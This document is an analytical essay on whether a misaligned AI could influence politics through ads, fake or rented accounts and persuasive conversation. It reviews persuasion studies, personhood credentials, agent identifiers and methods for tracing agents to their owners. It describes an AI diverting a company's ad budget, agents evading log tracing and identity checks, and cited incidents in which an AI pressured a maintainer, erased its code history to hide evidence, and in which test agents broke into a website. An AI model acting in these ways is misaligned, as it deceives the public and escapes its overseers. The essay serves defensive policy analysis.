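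Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the targeted group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters whom a statistical model rated as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between these two effects was just statistically significant (P = 0.036). The effect on people who received the ads was probably somewhat larger, since 40% of the targeted group may have received none. Official records show who voted but not for whom, so the experiment could not detect voters who changed sides.

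Acronym spent $4.46 per matched voter, or about $2.70 for each person in the targeted group. If that spending produced 0.4 extra voters per 100 Biden leaners, each extra voter cost about $670. A misaligned AI with a furniture retailer's marketing budget could not gain many votes at that price.

Viewers can also engage with an ad without acting on it. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials of campaigns that reached many people and drew relatively high engagement but had no effect on registration.

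### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The best-known campaign to use fake accounts, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, also reached a large audience. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 32 million Americans had at least one of the campaign's posts in their Twitter feeds in the eight months before the 2016 election. The researchers surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users several times that year and collected the posts in their timelines.

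One percent of these users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts. The most exposed were strong Republicans, who were already likely to support Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Exposure was not meaningfully related to changes in people's views on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted.

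The estimated effect on voting was a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so the ends of that range are large enough to matter in a close state, though the study found no evidence of such an effect.

Eady and colleagues had no data on Facebook or Instagram, and they didn't know which posts people read. Exposure to the posts wasn't random, so other factors could have hidden an effect or made one appear where there was none. The study also didn't cover hacking, or any influence the campaign had by provoking a reaction among Americans. In CSMaP's *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, Eady warns against concluding that the wider Russian effort had no impact on the election or on faith in it.

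Buying more accounts would not necessarily have helped the Russian campaign. The busiest 1% of its accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts that appeared in users' timelines, mostly because ordinary people shared them. If an AI ran 10,000 accounts, 100 of them could likewise supply nearly all the posts people saw. AI agents that join communities and answer people may hold attention better than the accounts of 2016 did, but there is no comparable field study of them.

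### What happens when people talk to an AI

Unlike an ad, an AI in conversation can respond to a person's objections. In large UK experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 percentage points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Using personal data had little benefit.

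People seem to be harder to persuade about elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, a co-author, told Scientific American that the AI moved people by "a couple of percentage points", which he said was still substantially more than one would expect from campaign ads. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. The largest were in a 500-person trial about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which fits the idea that people are easier to persuade on subjects they have thought about less.

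AI changed people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders did in a 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers paired 6,923 people with AI models or human persuaders. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. No individual human persuader did better than the AI's average.

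Much of the effect fades, as follow-up surveys show.

| Trial | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | About 9.4 points across all models | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, US trial | About 2 points | About a third after several weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
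| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human persuaders | 7.3 points | No detectable effect after 5–10 months |

An AI that wants to influence a vote would do best to talk to people shortly before the vote. If the vote were a year away, the AI might have to talk to them repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Why the conversations work

AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI posing as an ordinary person on social media would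 face a similar limit, since an instant 300-word reply would look suspicious.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 study, people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Fact-checking would catch a careless AI but do little about one that used only true facts and left out any that favoured the other side.

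A misaligned AI wouldn't need the largest model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. They trained the second model on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions. An AI acting alone would have to collect or steal such data.

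### From opinion to action

Changing what people do may be more useful to a misaligned AI than changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, using 14,779 participants in the UK and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

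Across 15 versions of the first experiment, the effect on people's opinions was almost unrelated to the effect on whether they signed the petition (correlation 0.05). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

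An AI that wants letters sent to a legislator would therefore do better to target people who already share its position than to target opponents. Suppose 30% of the 50,000 people who looked at the retailer's ad already disliked the bill. If only one in 1,000 of them wrote a letter, the legislator would receive 15 letters from them, compared with two from people the ad had converted.

The effect on donations, like the effect on opinion, is large at first and then fades. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers, but when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group's conversations had a detectable effect. Fading matters less when the goal is a signature or donation, which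 only has to happen once, than when the goal is a lasting change of opinion.

### The paid participant and the stranger who scrolls past

The participants in all these conversations had agreed to take part in a study and were paid for it. The researchers therefore didn't have to compete to reach people and hold their attention, which is what an advertiser spends most of its budget on. In Acronym's campaign, about 1% of people who saw a promoted news story clicked on it, and 53% of videos played for at least two seconds, though two seconds is too short to present 37 claims.

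Participants in the 2025 UK experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so payment alone doesn't explain why they kept talking. People seem willing to continue a conversation once it starts, so the main difficulty is getting strangers to begin one. Those who agree may also be unusually interested in politics or open to argument.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cites this as a reason to doubt how far the results apply to real politics. The trials could understate or overstate the effect in real politics, because people who expect persuasion may resist it, while people who receive an unexpected political message from a stranger may ignore it. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to an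 AI or a human. That is closer to what a fake account would do, but the platform still arranged the conversation.

A misaligned AI could pay people to talk to it, as the researchers did. At their rate of £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 before fees, so 10,000 conversations would cost at least £28,000. These conversations could persuade people, but a national panel would have few members in any one legislator's district. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes the cost of finding an audience and estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. It concludes that chatbots were not yet much more useful for mass persuasion than existing methods, mainly because it is hard to get many people to talk to them, but warns that this may become easier.

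### Do influence campaigns shift opinion at all?

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that doubts remain about whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. This is good evidence that operators find AI useful, but it doesn't show that the campaigns change anyone's mind, because operators would find AI useful for writing reports to their superiors either way.

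The field experiments strongly support this doubt. People see far more political material than any one campaign can produce, and many have already decided. Those who see the most of a campaign often agree with it, as the strong Republicans did in 2016. The effect of even a good argument usually fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose work contains the best evidence for AI persuasion, add that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a less persuasive message can have more effect if it reaches more people.

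There is less reason to doubt that ads can influence small or unfamiliar decisions. The two large advertising experiments took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when voters had strong views and news coverage was heavy. A bill on purchases by AI agents might have no organised opposition and almost no news coverage. It is uncertain whether ads would work better in that case, but the 2020 results are a poor reason to assume they wouldn't.

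### Which goals does the evidence make plausible?

Current evidence makes it implausible that a misaligned AI could use ads and fake accounts to change a country's settled opinion on a well-known subject, or reliably decide a presidential election. Acronym had $8.9 million, experienced staff and eight months, and it moved turnout by fractions of a point. An AI that had less money and had to hide would probably do worse. A permanent change in people's values is even less plausible, since most of the effect of a long conversation disappears within a year.

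An AI could much more plausibly get people who already agree with it to do something easy. The petition experiments are direct evidence for this, although the AI would still have to find those people and get their attention. A few hundred genuine signatures or comments could matter in a local planning dispute.

The AI could also swing a close vote. The invented campaign changed 100 minds, and 100 people switching sides would reverse the result of a local referendum heading for defeat by fewer than 200 votes. But the AI would have to know in advance which vote would be that close, or pay for campaigns in many places and expect most of them to fail.

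If an AI needs one official's approval, evidence about persuasion in conversation is more relevant than evidence about advertising. In the first two experiments of the 2026 study of expert persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Those people had nothing at stake and heard only one side. An official can wait, ask colleagues and listen to opponents, and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured refused its change. But the AI could try many officials and needs only one to agree. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention an AI's auditors as possible targets. An AI can easily get their attention because they read its answers as part of their job.

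Delaying a rule may be easier than defeating it, since a legislature can postpone a decision without anyone changing their mind. An AI could encourage real people to object, and their objections might be enough to prompt another consultation. This is a reasonable inference from the petition results, but none of these experiments measured whether objections delay a decision.

An AI could also try to change what officials think the public wants, for example by distorting a poll. Experiments that measure voters' opinions would miss this effect, because the AI would not need to persuade any voters. Americans argued for years about how much influence the 2016 campaign had, although the Twitter study found no sign that it had changed votes. This shows why officials could be misled without any voters being persuaded, but not that they would act on a false impression.

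## Would identity checks work if an AI can use accounts that belong to real people?

An AI can mislead officials about public opinion partly because most websites can't check how many people are behind the comments they receive. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues note in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that bots submitted nearly 18 million comments in response.

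Identity checks could prevent much of this by making it harder to create accounts for invented people. They are less useful if an AI rents or steals a real person's account, and they don't stop an AI agent that a company has put in charge of its own accounts. In that case, someone has to limit what the agent can do with those accounts.

### What each check proves

| Check | What it proves | Cost to honest users | Does better AI weaken it? |
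|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Someone can receive texts at that number | Small, but companies can use the number to link a person's accounts | Very little |
| Payment card | Someone controls a valid card | Excludes people without a card | Very little |
| Photo of an identity document | Someone has a picture that looks like a valid document | Reveals a name and often an address, and excludes people without documents | Yes, a great deal |
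| Face scan | A camera seems to show a live face | Hands over sensitive data, and may fail more often for some groups of people | Yes, if the person uses their own device |
| Proof of personhood | One real human obtained a credential | Takes time to enrol, sometimes in person | Very little, if enrolment includes an offline step |

Phone numbers and payment cards have never been good evidence that two accounts belong to different people, because one person can get many of both. Phone verifications are cheap in many countries, and virtual cards let people get around card checks. AI hardly affects either check, because people can already get around them without it.

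AI has done the most damage to checks that rely on pictures. In 2024, Adler and colleagues warned that AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and image and video generation has improved since. Fraudsters didn't always need AI for such pictures, because they could already buy photos of real people holding up their passports. Official US guidance suggested asking applicants on a video call to move their heads, which would expose a recording, but AI-generated faces can increasingly do this live.

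A passport chip is much harder to fake than a picture of the passport because it holds a copy of the owner's details with the government's digital signature. An AI that can generate a perfect image of a passport still can't produce that signature. Many identity cards in the United States have no such chip, so websites there often have to accept a photo or video.

### How a personhood credential works

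Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to one real human, ideally without revealing which one. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that does this. It relies on two things that Adler and colleagues say AI can't do, which are to pass as a person face to face and to break modern cryptography. The process has six steps:

1. A person applies to an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer asks for something an AI can't produce from a distance, such as a passport chip, an eye scan on a trusted machine, or the word of people it has already accepted.
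2. The issuer checks that it hasn't given this person a credential before. If it uses passports, it can cross the passport number off a list without recording which credential the person received.
3. The person's phone creates two linked numbers, known as keys. The secret key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
4. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that it holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list. It does so with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website doesn't learn which key it is.
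5. The phone also calculates a code for that website. The website stores the code and can refuse a second account with the same one.
6. After a set time the credential expires, and the person has to renew it.

The code in the fifth step is what holds each person to one account while keeping their name private. If k is the secret key and w is the website's name, the code is

c = H(k, w),

where H is a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The same person always produces the same code on the same website, so someone whom the website has banned can't come back as a new user. On another website w is different, so the code is too, and the two sites can't work out that they share a visitor. The issuer doesn't learn where anyone uses the credential.

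Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. A single issuer would limit fake accounts more tightly, but it could also shut someone out of much of the internet. Suppose a website accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential. One person could then open 15 accounts, and a network of 10,000 accounts would need credentials from at least 667 people.

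Each way of limiting people to one credential has a weakness. Requiring an official identity document would exclude the roughly 850 million people who don't have one. Almost everyone can provide a fingerprint or iris scan, but an issuer that uses these must handle sensitive data and trust the machines that collect it. Having people vouch for each other requires no documents or scans, but makes it hard to detect someone who joins twice through separate circles of friends. Lost phones are also a problem, because an issuer that keeps no record of who holds which credential can't easily tell which one to cancel.

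### What was in use by late 2026

The largest system is World ID, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. It had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By the spring of 2026, World reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). Even if all of them used Facebook, they would be only 0.6% of its roughly 3 billion users. A large social network that required World ID today would lose nearly all its users.

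World is trying to change this. *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up and has opened its software so that any app can use it. In July, its foundation raised $52 million to expand on services such as Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Its identity app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but users still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are human (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). The visit is inconvenient, but it keeps software out because it has to be made offline.

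For years World offered people cryptocurrency to have their eyes scanned. It is now winding down those rewards and hopes to charge businesses for verification instead, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. People who signed up for the money might also rent out their credentials, so the rewards may have weakened the system even as they brought in more users. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World ID. Adler and two of his co-authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, though the paper endorses no particular system.

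The European Union's digital identity wallet is a phone app that will hold documents such as identity cards and driving licences, with state registers confirming the details. Member states were supposed to offer it by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. A Latvian official has since said that practically no country will meet it, and the wallet is now likely to launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). The wallet will be optional, so a website that wants to keep users who don't use it will still need another way to let them in.

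Age checks are the identity checks ordinary users are most likely to encounter. Since July 2025, the United Kingdom has required pornographic and some other websites to check that visitors are adults. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. These laws do little against fake accounts because they don't require sites to check whether the same person has already signed up, so one adult could pass the age check for a hundred accounts.

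Age-check laws may still make proof of personhood easier to introduce, because the two use overlapping technology. In September 2026 World released a free toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs, and age checks are among its intended uses (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). A website that can already check that a visitor is over 18 without learning their name would need only a few more steps to check that the visitor is new.

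### Rented and stolen accounts

All these checks show who opened an account at sign-up, but someone or something else may be running it a week later. Adler and colleagues expected "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them to an AI, to appear wherever one credential could open many accounts. A similar trade already exists for captchas, which people solve for bots at a fraction of a cent each.

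Paying people to open accounts would cost far more than buying phone verifications. On RentAHuman, customers offered workers a median of $13 to open an account. At that rate, 200 accounts would cost $2,600, compared with $20 for 200 UK phone verifications. That would ruin many spammers, but an AI that controlled a marketing budget could afford it. If the account owners had to renew their credentials every month and charged $13 each time, the total would be $31,200 a year.

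The real price would probably be higher on a popular website. If the site allows one account per person, anyone who rents theirs out has to give it up, and if the site bans the account, they can't open another. Few people would risk losing access to Instagram for $13. Most people never use small local forums or government consultation pages, so they would lose almost nothing by renting out accounts there, and a few dozen voices can influence a decision in those places. However, an AI that rented accounts from 200 people could be exposed by any of them.

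An AI could steal an account instead of getting the owner's consent. A stolen account comes with a history and people who trust it. The agent that wore down a Linux maintainer was using a real contributor's account. Requiring people to renew their credentials regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Making credentials easy to replace also helps victims, but if it is too easy, people can falsely claim to have lost one and end up with two.

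Platforms could instead look for signs that software is running a verified account. Adler and colleagues mention activity at all hours of the day, but an AI could avoid this sign by being active only during working hours. A ban on verified users handing their accounts to software would therefore be hard to enforce, and many users have good reasons to let software run their accounts.

### When a company hands over the account

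A delegated account is a verified account that a person or company owns and lets an AI agent operate. The furniture retailer's ad account is one example. The phone number, the payment card and the director's passport are all genuine, and the agent didn't lie to get them. If the platform asked for a new face scan, an employee would probably provide it without thinking much about it.

Proof of personhood is poorly suited to company accounts, even if it works perfectly. Each credential belongs to one person, but several employees may run a shop's page, which belongs to the company. If the platform tied the page to the marketing manager, it would know that a real person was responsible, but she might not know that her AI agent was campaigning against a bill.

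The retailer can do more by narrowing the agent's permissions. It could let the agent write ads but not publish them, or let it publish only ads that link to the shop's own product pages. Software can enforce a rule about links without judging what an ad means. If an ad against the purchase-approval bill had to link to a product page, it would look odd and couldn't send readers to a petition. The retailer could also deny the agent access to email and to accounts it doesn't need for selling furniture.

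A spending cap works only if it is narrow enough. Suppose the retailer limits the agent to the $100,000 a month it already spends on ads. The agent could divert 5% of that and buy 200,000 impressions at $25 per thousand without exceeding the limit. If the retailer also set a $200 limit on ads that don't promote a product, the agent could buy only 8,000. Posts, replies and emails cost almost nothing to send, so a spending cap doesn't affect them, and the retailer would need to limit how many the agent can send.

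Human approval would catch many of the remaining problems, but people have little time for it. If the agent takes 300 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer needs ten hours a day and would soon start clicking "approve" without reading. If the retailer requires approval only when the agent writes to an official, pays a new supplier or raises a new subject, the reviewer might get ten requests a day, which would take 20 minutes to check.

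*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this shortage will get worse. In its economic model, AI keeps reducing the cost of doing a task, but the cost of checking the work falls much less because it depends on human time. Companies then gain by letting agents work unchecked, while other people bear part of the risk. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure what companies do. The paper also warns against using AI to check AI, since the two may have the same blind spots. This is a particular concern with a misaligned AI, because a second copy of the same model might share its goals.

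Even with more time to review the ad about red tape, a manager who sees only that ad has little reason to reject it, because it is lawful and may be accurate. She would be more likely to spot the problem if she saw a monthly list of everything the agent had published on subjects other than furniture.

A list like that depends on reliable logs. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 rewrote its code history to remove evidence, so the retailer should keep its logs somewhere the agent can't edit them. The ad platform's own records help because the agent can't change what the platform has already charged for.

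### Labels and identifiers for agents

A label could show readers that software runs an account. Some platforms already let owners declare this, and some places have laws on it, but Adler and colleagues point out that such rules generally cover the use of AI and not who is behind it. A label would also do little about the retailer's ad, because readers already know that companies use software for marketing, and the label wouldn't show that the software had chosen the subject.

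An identifier shows websites and other programs which agent is acting and, in some designs, that it acts for a real person. In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets people with a World ID lend their verified status to an agent. Once the owner links the agent to their World ID, a website can confirm that the agent acts for a verified human, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, observes that a company founded to protect humans from bots now helps bots use a person's verified status. Others are working on shared standards, including Know Your Agent, which covers agents' identities and the authority their owners give them (Decentralized Identity Foundation, 2026, *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*).

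These tools make it easier to tell a customer's assistant from a bot network, and they give owners a reason to supervise their agents. Under the scheme Adler and colleagues describe, a person who ignores harm done by their agent could lose the right to have verified agents on that website. A website could also see that several agents belong to the same person, without learning who that is. If the retailer's agent ran 200 invented shopkeepers on a site that required identifiers, the site could see that all 200 had the same owner.

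A voluntary scheme might achieve some of this too. Honest owners would have a reason to verify their agents, so once most of them had joined, websites could treat any agent without an identifier as suspicious.

An identifier doesn't show what an agent is trying to do. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can prove its identity and then exaggerate its abilities to win work. The paper's system therefore tests each agent's current condition, in addition to giving it a permanent identifier and signed statements about its permissions. Before two agents work together, one challenges the other to prove, for example, how busy it is and whether it still has the right context for the task. In trials the checks took seconds and cost less than a dollar. But a goal is much harder to test than a workload, and the retailer's agent could pass every part of the test.

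### Tracing an agent to its owner

An agent that acts without an identifier may still leave records with the company that hosts its model. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI noticed strange activity in its tests, but nobody could identify the source until the two investigations were combined. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quicker way to connect what a victim sees with what the host records.

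An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in something the agent is about to read. If the agent is answering messages, the signal could be an unusual reference number in a reply. The agent passes the text to its model, so the number appears in the host's logs. The investigator asks the host to search its logs from a short period for that number. The host finds the session and the customer account behind it, and can warn the customer or stop the agent. The investigator doesn't see anyone else's conversations.

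In the trials, whenever an exact marker reached the logs intact, the host could find it with a simple text search. But software that summarises or rewrites incoming text can remove the marker. For owners who try to hide, the researchers used combinations of broader features that tend to survive rewording, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking. The table shows the results when they planted five features at a time.

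| Type of agent | Sessions found | Found when the owner deliberately altered the features | Unrelated sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Altering the features can also make the agent perform worse. In separate runs, it cut the share of hacking exercises the agent solved from 39% to 17%. But owners of conversational agents could hide fairly well, and conversation matters most for influence.

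Even a low rate of false matches can flag many innocent conversations. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the search period, a rate of 1.5% would flag 150 innocent ones. With nine planted features and a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2%, or 20 conversations, but the search then found only 79% of the marked conversations. The search produces a shortlist for someone to investigate, and a host shouldn't suspend a customer based on that list alone.

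A misaligned AI may be easier to trace than a criminal's agent. Its owner doesn't know anything is wrong, so they have no reason to filter what the AI reads, and an exact marker might be enough to trace it. If the agent can read messages only through its hosted model, the marker is in the logs before the agent can react to it. An agent could write software to filter its own messages, but Chocron and colleagues tested only filters that an operator had set up.

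The method doesn't cover models that people run on their own machines, and it depends on hosts that keep logs and answer requests. The trials used synthetic conversations and purpose-built hacking exercises, so the figures could differ on a busy commercial service. Someone must also suspect an agent before they can trace it. Nobody would need to trace the retailer's ad, since it carries the retailer's name. Tracing would be more useful against the invented shopkeepers, because it could show that they and the ad came from the same customer.

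### The case against checking everyone

Broad identity checks would burden billions of people to stop a much smaller number of fake accounts. People who criticise a government, an employer or a violent relative often depend on anonymity. Some of them could stay silent even if a credential kept their names secret, because they would have to trust mathematics that few people can check. If someone refused to use one, others might dismiss their posts as a bot's.

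Identity checks would exclude many people besides dissidents. In addition to the 850 million people without official documents, Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. Refugees and people who change their name or country could lose access when they most need it. The harm would be smaller if websites required proof only for extra features and left the basic service open.

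Checks that collect documents also create a risk that the documents will be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The supplier had used the documents to review appeals about age. Personhood credentials would reduce this risk because websites wouldn't receive the documents. But a dishonest website could still trick people into uploading a passport by claiming that their credential needed renewing.

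From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the real names of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular online services, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the law down as a violation of free speech. A personhood credential would avoid the worst of these problems because it doesn't give websites users' names. A hostile government could still deny credentials to its critics, which might attract less attention than arresting them.

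A more optimistic view is that companies will solve the problem once bots become intolerable. A social network full of bots would lose its users, so its owners would have a strong reason to adopt strict measures, and users would accept the inconvenience. Networks could charge a small fee for each account, or a large email provider could vouch for customers whose accounts had looked normal for years. Many people also protect themselves already by ignoring messages from strangers and listening mainly to people they know.

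This argument is convincing for spam, but much less so for a careful AI. Networks react to what annoys their users, and a few hundred polite accounts that comment on local news wouldn't annoy anyone. The AI could pass a test based on an account's age by waiting. Such measures would affect the retailer's agent even less, because it is a paying customer that already meets the rules. The optimistic view also makes the privacy objection more urgent. If platforms wait until bots are unbearable, they may adopt whatever check is ready, and a passport upload is easier to introduce in a hurry than a system of independent issuers.

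Proof of personhood therefore makes most sense where the number of people taking part matters, such as in petitions, opt-in surveys and public consultations. Invented people do the most damage there, and real people give up little by proving once that they exist. A parliament could accept every comment on the purchase-approval bill but report separately how many came from verified people. That count would exclude the invented shopkeepers, although the retailer could still submit a comment in its own name, possibly written by its agent.

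## How can chokepoints be compared when an AI can switch routes?

The influence an AI loses after switching to the best method still open is a better guide to a control's value than the control's strictness. For example, if a parliament counted only comments from verified people, an AI could stop submitting comments from invented shopkeepers and buy more ads instead, so even a strict control might reduce its influence very little.

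### Routes as a chain of needs

An influence campaign needs money, accounts, reach and feedback, and an AI can meet each need in several ways.

| Need | Ways to meet it |
|---|---|
| Money | A company's budget, cryptocurrency, a willing helper |
| Accounts | A delegated account, fake accounts, rented or stolen accounts |
| Reach | Ads, posts from many accounts, hired speakers, news outlets |
| Feedback | Polling panels, live ad tests, simulated respondents |

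A route combines one choice from each row, but some routes need very little from one row. For example, pitching an article to an editor costs almost nothing, and an AI could skip feedback if it accepted a weaker message.

The worth of a control is the share of influence it removes once the AI has chosen again:

W = 1 − A / B.

Here B is what the best route delivers for a given budget before the control, and A is what the best route delivers afterwards. The best route may not be the same in both cases.

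In this invented example, an AI can spend $1,000 on ads, fake accounts or hired speakers. The table shows how many units of contact with the public it gets.

| | Ads | Fake accounts | Hired speakers | Best route | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 60 | 30 | 100 | n/a |
| Control that cuts ads by 90% | 10 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 40% |
| Control that doubles every price | 50 | 30 | 15 | 50 | 50% |

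The control on ads is much stricter, but the AI avoids most of its effect by moving to fake accounts. It can't avoid the price rise, because all three routes cost money. A weaker control on a shared step can therefore be more effective than a strong one on a single route. Even a complete ban on ads would remove only 40%, because the AI would already have switched to another route.

A control's value also depends on which others are in place, so testing controls one at a time would miss part of it. Cutting fake accounts by 90% achieves nothing by itself because the AI was using ads. Combining that cut with the control on ads leaves hired speakers as the best route and raises the loss from 40% to 70%.

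### When routes fill up or depend on each other

The example assumes that the AI can put all its money into one route. In practice, a route eventually runs out of new people. Suppose ads can supply at most 400 contacts, fake accounts 240 and hired speakers 120, and the AI has $10,000. It would spend $4,000 on each of the first two routes, reaching their limits, and the last $2,000 on speakers, for a total of 700 contacts. The control on ads would reduce the total to 380, and doubling every price would reduce it to 460.

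The ranking has reversed. With a large budget, the AI is already using the second and third routes, so it can't replace its lost ads by moving there. The price rise has less effect because the AI gives up its least productive spending first. If the AI had only $4,000, as in the original example, the price rise would work better.

Routes can also depend on each other. Suppose people take an ad seriously only if people who seem to be their neighbours repeat its message, so each useful contact requires both an ad and a fake account. At the original prices, the AI gets 37.5 useful contacts per $1,000. The control on ads cuts this to 8.6, because it makes ads ten times as expensive and nothing can replace them.

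| Assumption | Loss from the control on ads | Loss from doubling every price |
|---|---|---|
| The AI uses its single best route | 40% | 50% |
| Routes fill up and the AI has $10,000 | 46% | 34% |
| The AI needs ads and fake accounts together | 77% | 50% |

If hired speakers could replace the ads in the last case, the loss from the control on ads would fall to 47%. A defender therefore has to know which methods can replace which others, and this is harder to find out than prices.

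Networks can also rebuild. *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking* (Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues, 2020) models drug networks that add new links after the police remove some participants. Removing people who are easily replaced does little. In one small example, the police remove the participant who would be the best target if the network couldn't rebuild. This lets a dealer form a new link, and the rebuilt network moves more drugs than the original.

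Banning one route might help an AI that had settled for the first one that worked, because the ban would force it to look for others. An AI that had already compared every route would be unlikely to benefit.

### What happened when banks cut off spammers

The best historical test of this reasoning comes from spam email. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything spammers needed to sell medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money.

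| What the spammers needed | Alternatives | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | About 900 accredited companies registered addresses | Often under $1 in bulk |
| Computer to host the site | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked machines | Cheap and available on demand |
| Bank to accept card payments | Few banks knowingly took such customers | Days or weeks, plus setup fees |

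Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam that researchers studied. A concentrated service is a chokepoint only if it is also hard to replace. One company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but a spammer who lost an address there could easily buy another elsewhere. Banks were slower to replace. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study, and many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

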